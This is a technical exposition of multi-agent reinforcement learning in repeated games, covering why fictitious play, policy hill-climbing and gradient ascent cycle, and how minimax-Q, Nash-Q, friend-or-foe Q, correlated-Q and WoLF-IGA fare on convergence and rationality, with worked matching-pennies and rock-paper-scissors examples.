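Both players earn more by cycling than they would at the equilibrium. In every round of the cycle exactly one of them earns a dollar, while at the equilibrium they earn an average of 67 cents between them. Each player's long-run average payoff stays above 40 cents, compared with 33 cents at the equilibrium.

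Play also fails to converge in games other than Shapley's. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) reports that James Jordan found a similar six-step cycle in 1993 in a game with three players and two actions each. It also cites a result that the players' average play never converges when two players follow a repeating cycle of more than four steps in a game whose equilibrium uses every action. A stable four-step cycle, like the one in matching pennies, is the exception. In some games with three actions per player, play doesn't even follow a regular cycle, and *Fictitious Play in 3x3 Games* (2007) mentions a 1992 example in which play is chaotic.

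### Policy hill-climbing

The algorithms so far can't play a mixed policy on purpose, and it is natural to blame that for their failure. Policy hill-climbing (PHC), which Bowling and Veloso used as the starting point for their own algorithm, removes this limit. The learner updates its Q-values in the usual way, but it also stores a probability $\pi(s,a)$ for each action and changes these probabilities gradually. After each round it takes

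$$\min\left( \pi(s,a), \; \frac{\delta}{|A_i| - 1} \right)$$

from every action except the one with the highest Q-value, and gives the total to that action. Here $\delta$ is the learning rate for the policy and $|A_i|$ is the number of actions. With $\delta = 0.02$, a player of rock-paper-scissors who starts from equal probabilities and finds that paper looks best moves to 35.3% on paper and 32.3% on each of the others. If $\delta$ is large enough, the learner jumps straight to the best-looking action, which is Q-learning.

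PHC is rational because, against an opponent whose strategy has stopped changing, its Q-values converge to the correct values and its policy then moves step by step to the best action. PHC can also play mixed strategies, but that isn't enough to make it converge in self-play. Bowling found that it circled the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors for a million rounds without getting any closer.

Matching pennies shows why. Let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 show heads, and suppose that both players' Q-values are always accurate. Player 1 raises $a$ at a constant speed whenever $b$ is above one half and lowers it whenever $b$ is below. Player 2 lowers $b$ at the same speed whenever $a$ is above one half and raises it whenever $a$ is below. The point $(a, b)$ travels around a diamond centered on the equilibrium, along which $|a - \tfrac12| + |b - \tfrac12|$ stays constant.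 Each player's probability passes through one half without stopping, because at that moment the other player's probability is farthest from one half. In practice, Q-values lag behind the opponent's policy, so each player turns around too late, which tends to push the path outward.

### Infinitesimal gradient ascent

PHC takes equally large steps however much better the best action is. Gradient ascent adjusts the policy in proportion to the advantage, so its steps become small when the two actions are nearly equal. Singh and colleagues analyzed it in games with two players and two actions. If $V_1(a, b)$ is player 1's expected payoff and $h$ is the step size, player 1 updates

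$$a \leftarrow a + h \, \frac{\partial V_1(a, b)}{\partial a},$$

and player 2 does the same with $b$ and its own payoff. If a step would take a probability below 0 or above 1, the player stops at the limit. Infinitesimal gradient ascent (IGA) is the idealized version in which $h$ shrinks to zero and the policies move continuously.

IGA is rational because the slope of a player's expected payoff is constant when the opponent's strategy is fixed. The player moves steadily to the better pure strategy, or stays where it is if both actions are equally good.

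In matching pennies $V_1 = (2a-1)(2b-1)$ and player 2's payoff is the negative of that, so the policies follow

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 4b - 2, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = 2 - 4a.$$

At $(1/2, 1/2)$ both rates are zero. To see what happens elsewhere, let $x = a - \tfrac12$ and $y = b - \tfrac12$, so that $dx/dt = 4y$ and $dy/dt = -4x$. The squared distance from the equilibrium then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}(x^2 + y^2) = 2x(4y) + 2y(-4x) = 0.$$

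The pair of policies circles the equilibrium at a constant distance. If player 1 starts at 80% heads and player 2 at 50%, each player's probability of heads swings between 20% and 80% forever. If the pair starts too far out for its circle to fit in the square of possible policies, it moves along the square's edges until it reaches the largest circle that fits.

The two terms in the sum explain the cycle. Player 1's squared distance from one half changes at the rate $8xy$, which is twice its current expected payoff. Player 1 therefore moves away from its equilibrium strategy while it is winning and back toward it while it is losing. Player 2 does the same, and since one player's win is the other's loss, the two changes cancel in the sum. Bowling and Veloso's WoLF modification uses this pattern by making players learn more slowly while they are winning.

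Real learners take steps of some finite size $h$. One step changes $x$ to $x + 4hy$ and $y$ to $y - 4hx$, so the new squared distance is

$$(x + 4hy)^2 + (y - 4hx)^2 = (1 + 16h^2)(x^2 + y^2).$$

The players now spiral outward. With $h = 0.01$, the squared distance grows by 0.16% per step, so the distance doubles about every 870 steps, or five and a half laps. If the players start at a distance of 0.1, they reach the edge of the square after about 2,000 steps.

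Shrinking the steps only partly solves the problem. If the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum, as with the steps of $k^{-2/3}$ at iteration $k$ that Singh and colleagues suggest, the growth factors multiply to a finite number and the outward drift eventually dies out. But every factor is at least 1, so the distance never decreases as long as both players use the same step size and stay away from the edges. The $k^{-2/3}$ steps also have an infinite sum, so the players never stop circling. The same two conditions on step sizes make single-agent Q-learning converge.

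### What the theorem on average payoffs leaves out

Singh and colleagues proved that if both players use IGA in a two-player, two-action game, either their policies converge to a Nash equilibrium, or the policies don't converge but the players' average payoffs still converge to those of a Nash equilibrium.

The proof depends on two numbers, $u$ and $u'$. If $r_{ij}$ is player 1's payoff when player 1 chooses action $i$ and player 2 chooses action $j$, then $u = r_{11} - r_{12} - r_{21} + r_{22}$, and $u'$ is the same combination of player 2's payoffs. In matching pennies, $u = 4$ and $u' = -4$. Policies can circle only if $u$ and $u'$ have opposite signs and the equilibrium lies strictly inside the square. If $u$ and $u'$ have the same sign, as when both players are paid for matching, or if either is zero, the policies end up at an equilibrium on the boundary of the square. When the policies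 circle, the average payoff over each lap equals the payoff at the center.

Bowling calls this one of the first convergence results for a rational multiagent learner but considers its notion of convergence weak, because the theorem guarantees only that the average payoff converges, while the current payoff can keep changing. On the largest circle in matching pennies, player 1's expected payoff swings between a gain of 50 cents and a loss of 50 cents twice per lap.

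Failure to converge would be a bigger problem in games with several states. A learner estimates the value of an action partly from the value of the state it leads to. If players in that later state keep cycling, its value cycles too. Bowling points out that an agent could finally make the right decision in an earlier state and see no benefit, because play in the later state happened to be at a bad point in its cycle when the reward arrived.

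The theorem also assumes that each player sees the other's mixed strategy, and it covers only games with two players and two actions each. With three actions, even the averages can fail to converge, as in Shapley's game, where fictitious play cycles. Biggar and Papadimitriou proved that the same cycles are stable under the continuous-time version of fictitious play and under the replicator dynamic, a model from evolutionary biology that is also the continuous-time form of a common no-regret algorithm.

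### No-regret learners

That algorithm is multiplicative weights. Each player multiplies the probability of every action by a factor that depends on what the action would have earned, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one:

$$x_{t+1}(a) = \frac{x_t(a) \, e^{\eta r_t(a)}}{\sum_{a'} x_t(a') \, e^{\eta r_t(a')}},$$

where $r_t(a)$ is the reward that action $a$ would have earned in round $t$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Against an opponent who shows heads 70% of the time, heads earns 0.8 more per round than tails on average. With $\eta = 0.1$, a player who starts at fifty-fifty would typically be showing heads more than 99.9% of the time after 100 rounds. Multiplicative weights is therefore rational against such an opponent.

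A no-regret algorithm is not necessarily rational in Bowling and Veloso's sense. Suppose a learner plays the best action against a fixed opponent in every round except rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, when it plays the worst. After a million rounds it has made only 20 mistakes, so its average regret goes to zero. But its policy never converges, because it always makes another mistake. The no-regret property limits the learner's total losses but does not constrain its play in any particular round.

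Having no regret does not make learners converge in self-play either. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) studied a large family of no-regret algorithms called follow the regularized leader. A player using one of these algorithms chooses the mixed strategy that maximizes the total payoff it would have earned so far, minus a penalty that discourages extreme strategies. Different penalties give different algorithms, including multiplicative weights and a version of gradient ascent. With any of them, in continuous time, the player's average regret up to time $t$ is at most a constant divided by $t$, whatever the opponents do.

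Even so, in any two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every action, the players return arbitrarily close to their starting point infinitely often, from almost every start. The proof has three steps:

1. Describe the state of play by how far each action's total payoff is ahead of or behind that of a reference action. As the players learn, a cloud of nearby starting points keeps its volume and so cannot shrink to a single point.
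2. Find a quantity that stays constant during play. As in IGA, one player moves away from its equilibrium strategy exactly as fast as the other moves toward its own. This keeps the payoff differences from growing without limit.
3. Apply a theorem by Henri Poincaré, which states that a system that preserves volume and stays within bounds keeps returning near almost every starting point.

For multiplicative weights in matching pennies, the constant quantity can be written as $a(1-a)b(1-b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the probabilities that players 1 and 2 play heads. It equals 1/16 at the equilibrium and less everywhere else, so players who start away from the equilibrium never reach it. Players who start inside the square of possible strategy pairs never reach its edge either, because the quantity is zero there. If player 1 starts at 80% heads and player 2 at 50%, the quantity is 0.04, and the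 path passes through the point where player 1 is at 50% and player 2 at 20%.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues also showed that the cycling persists when the two players use different penalties, and in networks where each player plays zero-sum games against several others. If no equilibrium uses every action, the players gradually stop using the actions that appear in no equilibrium and may then cycle among the rest. In zero-sum games, the players' policies can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure. Their result is for continuous time, but it shows that players can have low regret even if their policies never settle.

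### Games solvable by iterated dominance

Rational learners do converge in some games. An action is strictly dominated if another action gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. In some games, repeatedly removing dominated actions leaves each player with only one action, and these actions form the only equilibrium. Bowling argues that Q-learners and joint-action learners converge to this equilibrium. Each learner eventually stops playing its dominated actions except when exploring, which makes further actions unattractive to the others, until only the equilibrium actions are left.

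This argument works for joint-action learners but is incomplete for Q-learners. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting always yields exactly 1 more than cooperating, so it is dominant. A joint-action learner that knows the payoffs evaluates both actions using the same beliefs about the opponent, so it always prefers to defect.

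A Q-learner's estimates for its two actions come from different periods of play. Suppose both players choose at random between the two actions 10% of the time, and both estimate each action's value at about 3. If both begin to defect, each earns about 1 per round, and the estimate for defecting falls quickly. The estimate for cooperating stays high because the players rarely try it. Cooperating soon has the higher estimate again, and if both players return to it, they earn 3. Mutual defection is stable only once both players' estimates for cooperating have fallen below about 1.2.

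Wunder and colleagues found that from some starting values the players never settle and their play is chaotic. In one run the players averaged about 2.75 and 2.45 per round, while IGA converged to mutual defection and earned 1. Lower exploration rates make cooperation last longer. The result shows that dominance alone is not enough to make Q-learners converge. It doesn't directly contradict Bowling's argument, which assumes that exploration fades, because these learners keep a fixed exploration rate.

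### Team games

In a team game, all players receive the same reward, so each player's improvement helps the rest. Claus and Boutilier proved that in repeated team games, the probability that independent or joint-action Q-learners are playing a pure equilibrium approaches 1 under four conditions. The step sizes must shrink at the usual rate, every player must try each of its actions infinitely often, every action must always have some chance of being chosen, and the probability of exploring must fall to zero. The players can leave a combination of actions that is not an equilibrium as soon as one of them notices a better reply, but they can leave an equilibrium only if they explore a great deal within a short time, which becomes less and less likely.

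The equilibrium they reach may not be the best one. In one game, two agents each choose among three actions. They earn 10 if both choose their first action or both choose their third, 2 if both choose their second, a penalty $k$ if one chooses the first and the other the third, and 0 otherwise. Early on, when the partner still chooses at random, the first and third actions each earn $(10 + k)/3$ on average and the second earns 2/3. If $k$ is below −8, the second action looks better to both agents, and they tend to settle on the equilibrium worth 2. They reach an equilibrium worth 10 less often as the penalty gets larger.

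In a second example, the climbing game, individual improvements also stop short of the best outcome. That outcome gives both agents a reward of 11, but if one agent tries for it and the other makes a certain wrong choice, both lose 30. The agents first settle on a combination that gives 5. Agent B then finds an action that raises the reward to 6, agent A responds with one that raises it to 7, and they stay there because neither can improve on 7 alone. These changes are slow because by then the agents rarely explore, and each needs a lot of evidence to switch actions. Claus and Boutilier warn that this slowness may leave their guarantee with little practical value in complicated games.

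Joint-action learners have the information to do better, because they have reward estimates for every combination of actions and can detect that they are stuck at a poor equilibrium. Claus and Boutilier suggested that each agent value an action by its highest possible reward, weighted by the estimated probability that the partner will choose the matching action. In the first game, with a penalty of −10, agents using this rule reached an equilibrium with a reward of 10 every time. Independent learners can't use the rule because they don't have reward estimates for combinations of actions.

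## Algorithms that converge but are not rational

Best-response learners never settle in matching pennies because each keeps reacting to the other. An equilibrium learner, as Bowling calls it, computes its own part of a Nash equilibrium and plays it whatever the other players do.

The four best-known equilibrium learners extend Q-learning in the same way. Each keeps a value for every joint action $a$ in every state and updates it after each step:

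$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\, Q(s,a) + \alpha \left( r + \gamma V(s') \right).$$

Single-agent Q-learning sets $V(s')$ to the highest value available in the next state. This does not make sense when other players choose part of the joint action, and the four algorithms differ in what they use instead.

### Minimax-Q

Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, introduced minimax-Q for two-player zero-sum games. It judges a policy by how it does against the opponent that makes it look worst. If $a$ is now the learner's own action and $o$ the opponent's, the value of a state is

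$$V(s) = \max_{\pi} \min_{o} \sum_{a} \pi(a)\, Q(s,a,o).$$

The learner finds the maximizing $\pi$ by linear programming, a standard method for optimizing a quantity under linear constraints. In rock-paper-scissors, let $p_R$, $p_P$ and $p_S$ be the learner's probabilities and $v$ the average payoff it wants to guarantee. There is one constraint for each action the opponent might take:

- Against rock: $p_P - p_S \geq v$
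- Against paper: $p_S - p_R \geq v$
- Against scissors: $p_R - p_P \geq v$

Adding the three inequalities gives $0 \geq 3v$, so the learner can't guarantee more than zero. At $v = 0$, paper must be at least as likely as scissors, scissors at least as likely as rock, and rock at least as likely as paper, so each has probability one third. In games with several states, the learner solves a linear program like this after every step, using its current Q-values as the payoff table. This is slow, but in games with alternating turns, such as checkers, a simple search over pure actions is enough.

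The result doesn't depend on how the opponent plays, because the learner updates $Q(s,a,o)$ only on steps when the opponent chose $o$. If the opponent rarely plays scissors, the learner rarely updates its scissors entries, but they still approach the same numbers. Minimax-Q therefore has to see the opponent's actions, but not the opponent's rewards, which in a zero-sum game are the negatives of its own.

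Littman had no convergence proof in 1994 and gave one two years later with Csaba Szepesvári. The proof requires the usual step sizes, and the players must try every joint action in every state infinitely often. If two tables differ by at most $D$ in every entry, a policy that guarantees $v$ in one guarantees at least $v - D$ in the other. The minimax values therefore differ by at most $D$, and discounting shrinks the error by a factor of $\gamma$, as in the proof for a single agent.

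The proof shows that the Q-values converge, but this guarantees that the policy converges only if each state has a single minimax policy. In Moon's zero-sum game, any probability from 25% to 75% on the first row is equally safe. Tiny errors in the Q-table can then move the solution from one end of this range to the other, so the policy may keep changing.

### Why minimax-Q is not rational

Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 80% of the time and paper and scissors 10% each, with one dollar at stake per round. Paper wins an average of 70 cents a round, rock breaks even, and scissors loses 70 cents. A minimax-Q learner ends up playing each action a third of the time and breaks even, so over 1,000 rounds it earns about $700 less than it would by always playing paper. Minimax-Q fails the rationality criterion because the opponent is stationary and the only best response is to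 always play paper.

The minimax-Q learner has all the information it needs to do better. A joint-action learner keeps the same nine values and would play paper. Minimax-Q takes the minimum over every action the opponent could take, however unlikely, while the joint-action learner takes an average. Any algorithm whose final policy ignores the opponent's play will fail the same way in a game where no policy is best against everyone. It can still play a best response in games like the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is the best response to anything.

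Minimax-Q is useful because it can find the equilibrium policy of a game with many states without being given the payoffs and transitions in advance. Its convergence alone is not much of an achievement, since a program that never changes its policy also converges.

### The case for playing safe

In a zero-sum game, the minimax policy earns at least the value of the game, on average, against any opponent, even one that knows the policy exactly and adapts to it. Littman pointed out that an opponent can in principle trick an agent that keeps adapting, by leading it to learn a poor policy and then exploiting that policy. For example, the rock-heavy opponent could wait until the learner always plays paper and then switch to scissors.

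Critics later asked why a learner needs a mixed policy if it can keep adjusting whenever it becomes predictable. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* (2019), Littman conceded that the strict split between training and testing was awkward, but still thought it reasonable to want learning to produce a good fixed policy, as it does in other branches of machine learning.

The guarantee applies to the policy the learner eventually reaches, and an opponent can delay the learner in reaching it. If the opponent steers play into a few states, the learner sees little of the rest of the game and may play very badly there later. Even against a random opponent, minimax-Q's policy could still be beaten after a million training steps in Littman's soccer game. Littman considers R-Max, a later algorithm by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz, better in this respect. R-Max builds a model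 of the game and treats unfamiliar states as if they gave the highest possible reward, which draws the learner toward them. It plays near-optimally in all but a limited number of steps, which grows only polynomially.

But an algorithm can respond to its opponent and still be safe in the long run. Bowling notes that no-regret algorithms also average at least the value of a zero-sum game, because the best fixed action against the opponent's observed play earns at least that much. Against the rock-heavy opponent they would average close to 70 cents. However, they can lose for a while first, whereas the equilibrium policy has an expected payoff of at least zero in every round of rock-paper-scissors.

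Outside zero-sum games, playing safe can lead to much lower payoffs. In the coin game that rewards both players for matching, the minimax policy is to toss a fair coin, which guarantees only half of what they could get by agreeing on a side.

### Nash-Q

Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, extended the approach to games that are not zero-sum, building on an algorithm they had published in 1998. A Nash-Q learner keeps a table of Q-values for every player, so it must see everyone's rewards as well as their actions. In each state, the tables define a matrix game, called a stage game. The learner computes a Nash equilibrium of that game and uses each player's equilibrium payoff as the value of the state:

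$$V_i(s) = \text{Nash}_i\big(Q_1(s), \ldots, Q_n(s)\big).$$

The 1998 convergence proof relied on errors shrinking with every update, as they do in minimax-Q. Bowling's *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2000) showed that they do not always shrink. The numbers below come from the version of his counterexample in his thesis, with the error size set to 0.1. Each pair gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

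| Joint action | True values | Estimated values |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose their first action | 1, 1 | 1.1, 1.1 |
| Player 1 first, player 2 second | 0.8, 1.1 | 0.9, 1 |
| Player 1 second, player 2 first | 1.1, 0.8 | 1, 0.9 |
| Both choose their second action | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.8 |

Every estimate is within 0.1 of the truth. But in the true game the only equilibrium is for both players to choose their second action, worth 0.9 each, while in the estimated game the only equilibrium is for both to choose their first, worth 1.1. The value of the state is therefore off by 0.2. At a discount factor of 0.9, the next update gives the preceding state an error of 0.18, larger than any error in the old table. Since each game has only one equilibrium, the problem doesn't come from having to choose among several. The error disappears after another round of updates, so this small example invalidates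 the proof but doesn't show that Nash-Q fails to converge here.

Bowling strengthened the assumptions by requiring every stage game that arises during learning to have a single equilibrium, of the same kind in all of them. Either it is always a global optimum, which gives every player its highest possible payoff, or it is always a saddle point, where a player who deviates never hurts the other. The example violates this condition because its true equilibrium is a saddle point and its estimated one is a global optimum. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider it extremely unlikely that a game will meet such conditions throughout learning, and they consider the conditions hard to check in advance.

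The conditions are sufficient for Nash-Q to converge but may not be necessary. Hu and Wellman tested the algorithm in two grid games whose stage games violated the conditions. It converged every time in the first game, which has one set of equilibrium Q-values, but sometimes failed to converge in the second, which has three.

When there are several equilibria, separate learners can also choose different ones. Suppose two Nash-Q learners play the coin game in which both are paid for matching, and both have learned the payoffs perfectly. If one computes the equilibrium in which both show heads and the other computes the one in which both show tails, they mismatch in every round and earn nothing. Both policies have converged, but they don't form an equilibrium, and neither learner will change its policy, because neither uses the other's actual play to choose its own. Two minimax-Q learners can't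 have this problem, because in a zero-sum game any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other.

In a game with several states, the choice of equilibrium also affects the values of the states. A learner that picks the fair-coin equilibrium values the state at 50 cents, while one that picks heads values it at a dollar, so they also assign different values to the states that lead there. Shoham and colleagues conclude that the players need an "oracle" to coordinate their choices, which raises the question of why they should use learning to coordinate at all.

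### Friend-or-foe Q and correlated-Q

Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, avoided computing Nash equilibria by having the learner label every other player a friend or a foe, either from prior knowledge or by inferring the labels from their rewards. The learner assumes that its friends will help maximize its own payoff and its foes will minimize it. This is minimax-Q when all the others are foes, and when they are all friends, the value of a state is the highest entry for that state in the learner's own Q-table. After labeling the others, the learner needs to see only their actions and its own rewards.

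Both calculations keep errors from growing, so the values always converge. Whether the policies form an equilibrium depends on whether the labels fit the game. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, where a lone defector gets 4 and two defectors get 1 each, a friend-Q learner values the game at 4 because it expects the other player to cooperate while it defects. Two such learners both defect and get 1 every round, yet they still value the game at 4. Friends can still choose different equilibria, as in the coin game.

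Correlated-Q, which Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall introduced in 2002, replaces the Nash equilibrium with a correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared random signal recommends an action to each player, and no player can gain by ignoring its recommendation. In the coin game, the signal could recommend heads to both players half the time and tails to both the other half, which earns them a dollar each round. A linear program can find a correlated equilibrium even when the game is not zero-sum. But the players need a shared source of randomness and must agree on which equilibrium to use. One rule for choosing, called utilitarian, picks the equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

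| Algorithm | Value of a state | What the learner must observe | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | The payoff the learner can guarantee | Opponent's actions, own rewards | Proved for zero-sum games |
| Nash-Q | Its payoff in a Nash equilibrium | Everyone's actions and rewards | Proved if every stage game has a unique equilibrium of the same special kind |
| Friend-or-foe Q | The payoff its side can guarantee it | Everyone's actions, own rewards, who is a friend | Always, but to an equilibrium only if the labels fit |
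| Correlated-Q | Its payoff in a correlated equilibrium | Everyone's actions and rewards, a shared signal | Seen in experiments, without a proof |

Ozdaglar and colleagues see most update rules of this type as ways to compute an equilibrium rather than as something self-interested agents would naturally adopt, because these rules require coordination and heavy computation.

### Games where Q-values are not enough

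Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman showed in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (2005) that the approach has a deeper limit in general-sum games. Their example has two states and a discount factor of 0.75. Only player 1 has a choice in state 1, and only player 2 has one in state 2. The player with the choice can keep the game in the current state or send it to the other.

| | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward |
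|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps (state 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 sends (state 1) | 0 | 3 |
| Player 2 keeps (state 2) | 3 | 1 |
| Player 2 sends (state 2) | 0 | 0 |

Player 2 prefers to send when player 1 sends and keep when player 1 keeps, while player 1 prefers to do the opposite of player 2. The only stationary equilibrium is therefore mixed: player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12. This is surprising, because the players never move at the same time and have no hidden information.

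At the equilibrium, player 1's Q-values for keeping and sending are both 4. These equal values don't determine how often player 1 should send. That probability must make player 2 indifferent in state 2, so it depends on player 2's rewards. If the two zeros in player 2's column are changed to 0.25, player 1's equilibrium probability of sending falls from 2/3 to 1/2, but every equilibrium Q-value stays the same. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that for every game of this type, there is another with the same Q-values and a different equilibrium. A learner that derives its policy only from Q-values can't distinguish the two games, even if its Q-values are exact.

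The algorithms above fail in this game in different ways. Two friend-Q learners both send, so player 1 earns nothing, although it could get a discounted total of 4 by keeping. Two foe-Q learners both keep, although player 1 could get 9 by sending. Updates based on Nash or correlated equilibria reduce to letting the player in charge pick its highest-valued action, and starting from zero they never converge to the equilibrium values. They settle into a repeating cycle of five steps:

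1. Both players send.
2. Player 1 keeps and player 2 sends.
3. Both keep.
4. Both keep again.
5. Player 1 sends and player 2 keeps.

Zinkevich and colleagues call this sequence, played in reverse order, a cyclic equilibrium. The players rotate through a fixed list of stationary policies, and no player can gain by deviating at any point in the rotation. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that the utilitarian rule always leads to such a cycle in games of this type. A learner that followed one would fail Bowling and Veloso's convergence criterion, which requires a single stationary policy, even though no player would have a reason to deviate.

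Cycles also appeared in randomly generated games where both players choose at the same time. When each player had three actions, there were no stationary equilibria reached by any of the update rules tested in 26% of the largest games. The utilitarian rule found a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time.

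## Changing the learning rate to get both properties

Best-response learners are rational, but they can keep adjusting to each other without ever converging. Equilibrium learners converge but ignore what their opponents do. Bowling and Veloso tried to get both properties by changing only the learning rate of a best-response learner. Under their principle, "Win or Learn Fast" (WoLF), a player changes its strategy in small steps while winning and in large steps while losing.

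A losing player should learn quickly, but a winning player should be more careful because its opponent will probably change soon, and a policy tuned closely to the opponent's current play would then be out of date. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* explains the benefit from the opponent's side: a slow learner is easier to predict, which gives a faster learner a steadier target. WoLF changes only the size of each learning step, not its direction, so a player still moves toward a best response when its opponent's policy is fixed.

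Bowling found similar rules in other fields. In one model from evolutionary game theory, a population's mix of strategies changes faster when the population as a whole is doing badly. A splay tree, a data structure for searching, rearranges itself more after a slow search than after a quick one.

### WoLF-IGA

Bowling and Veloso (2001), in *Convergence of Gradient Dynamics with a Variable Learning Rate*, applied the principle to infinitesimal gradient ascent (IGA), which circles the equilibrium of matching pennies. Let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 choose their first action. The players update

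$$a \leftarrow a + h \, \ell_1 \frac{\partial V_1(a,b)}{\partial a}, \qquad b \leftarrow b + h \, \ell_2 \frac{\partial V_2(a,b)}{\partial b},$$

where $h$ shrinks to zero as in IGA. The new factors $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ switch between two positive values, $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$. Before play starts, player 1 picks a Nash equilibrium and notes its own strategy in it, $a^e$. Then

$$\ell_1 = \begin{cases} \ell_{\min} & \text{if } V_1(a,b) > V_1(a^e,b) \quad \text{(winning)} \\ \ell_{\max} & \text{otherwise (losing),} \end{cases}$$

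and player 2 does the same with its own payoff and equilibrium strategy.

Both sides of the comparison use the opponent's current strategy $b$. A player is therefore winning if it earns more against $b$ than its equilibrium strategy would, even if it earns less than its opponent. In matching pennies, the equilibrium strategy averages zero against any opponent, so a player is winning whenever its expected payoff is positive.

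Bowling and Veloso proved that if both players in a two-player, two-action game use WoLF-IGA with $\ell_{\max} > \ell_{\min}$, their strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium. With plain IGA, only the average payoffs are guaranteed to converge.

### The cases where speed does not matter

The proof follows the one that Singh and colleagues gave for IGA. Let $r_{ij}$ and $c_{ij}$ be the payoffs of players 1 and 2 when player 1 chooses action $i$ and player 2 chooses action $j$. As before, $u = r_{11} - r_{12} - r_{21} + r_{22}$, and $u'$ is the same combination of player 2's payoffs. If neither is zero, the slopes of the players' payoffs are

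$$\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial a} = u\,(b - b^*), \qquad \frac{\partial V_2}{\partial b} = u'\,(a - a^*),$$

where

$$a^* = \frac{c_{22} - c_{21}}{u'}, \qquad b^* = \frac{r_{22} - r_{12}}{u}.$$

The center of the dynamics, $(a^*, b^*)$, is the only point where both slopes are zero. It may lie outside the square of possible strategy pairs.

As with any rational learners, if the strategies converge, they converge to a Nash equilibrium.

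Whether the players' strategies converge depends on the signs of $u$ and $u'$. Changing the learning rates doesn't change the sign of any slope as long as the rates stay positive, so most of the argument for IGA still works.

**One of them is zero.** If $u = 0$, player 1's slope doesn't depend on what player 2 does. Player 1 moves steadily to one of its pure strategies, or doesn't move if the slope is zero. Player 2 then faces a fixed opponent and settles too. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, for example, $u$ and $u'$ are both zero and each player moves steadily toward defecting.

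**They have the same sign.** The players' interests are roughly aligned. In the coin game that pays both players a dollar for matching, both end up playing heads if both start above 50% heads, and tails if both start below. If one starts above and the other below, each moves toward the other's side until one crosses 50%, and then both move to the side that player crossed to.

The learning rates can then determine which equilibrium the players reach. Suppose player 1 starts at 80% heads and player 2 at 30%, and $\ell_{\min}$ is a quarter of $\ell_{\max}$. If both players compare themselves with the heads equilibrium, player 1 counts as winning, because it does better against player 2's mostly tails strategy than it would by always showing heads. Player 2 counts as losing. Player 1 therefore moves slowly toward tails while player 2 moves quickly toward heads, and they end up at heads. If both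 compare themselves with the tails equilibrium, the speeds are reversed and they end up at tails.

**They have opposite signs and the center is outside the square.** At least one of $a^*$ and $b^*$ is then outside $[0, 1]$. If it is $a^*$, the slope $u'(a - a^*)$ never changes sign, so player 2 moves in one direction until it reaches a pure strategy, and player 1 then converges too. The players also converge if the center is on the edge of the square.

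### The case where speed matters

The remaining case, with opposite signs and the center inside the square, includes matching pennies. The center is the only equilibrium, so both players must use it as their benchmark. Under IGA, their strategies circle it forever.

Player 1's payoff is a straight-line function of $a$, so the amount by which player 1 beats its equilibrium strategy is the slope times the distance:

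$$V_1(a,b) - V_1(a^*,b) = (a - a^*) \, \frac{\partial V_1}{\partial a}.$$

This is positive exactly when following the slope moves $a$ further from $a^*$. A player is therefore winning exactly when it is moving away from its equilibrium strategy, so WoLF makes players move away slowly and come back quickly.

Player 1's margin is $u(a-a^*)(b-b^*)$ and player 2's is $u'(a-a^*)(b-b^*)$. These have opposite signs, so exactly one player is winning except when a player crosses its equilibrium strategy. The players swap roles whenever either crosses its equilibrium strategy, and the learning rates are therefore constant within each of the four quadrants around the center.

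Let $x = a - a^*$ and $y = b - b^*$. While the rates are constant, the quantity

$$\ell_2 |u'| \, x^2 + \ell_1 |u| \, y^2$$

does not change, so the path within a quadrant is a quarter of an ellipse. In matching pennies, where $|u| = |u'|$, equal rates give the circle of plain IGA. Under WoLF, the ellipse is always shorter in the direction of the winning player, who is moving away, and longer in the direction of the losing player, who is coming back. Each quarter therefore ends closer to the center than it began, by a factor of $\sqrt{\ell_{\min}/\ell_{\max}}$. After four quarters the distance has shrunk by

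$$\left( \frac{\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}} \right)^2.$$

In other games, $|u|$ and $|u'|$ may differ, which makes the path wider in one direction, but this effect cancels out over a full lap.

For example, suppose that in matching pennies $\ell_{\min}$ is half of $\ell_{\max}$, and the players start at 50% and 70% heads, a distance of 0.2 from the equilibrium.

| Stage | Player 1's heads | Player 2's heads | Distance from equilibrium | Winning until the next row |
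|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 70% | 0.2 | Player 1 |
| After one quarter | 64.1% | 50% | 0.141 | Player 2 |
| After two | 50% | 40% | 0.1 | Player 1 |
| After three | 42.9% | 50% | 0.071 | Player 2 |
| After a full lap | 50% | 55% | 0.05 | Player 1 |

The second lap ends at a distance of 0.0125, and each further lap divides the distance by four again.

This calculation assumes that the path stays inside the square. If the players start near a corner, one of them may first hit an edge and stay there while the other keeps moving. With equal rates, the players would follow ellipses around the center, and the largest ellipse that fits in the square touches an edge at a point where one player is at its equilibrium strategy. Every path around the center eventually crosses the line between that point and the center, so it ends up on or inside this ellipse, and from there the spiral never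 reaches an edge.

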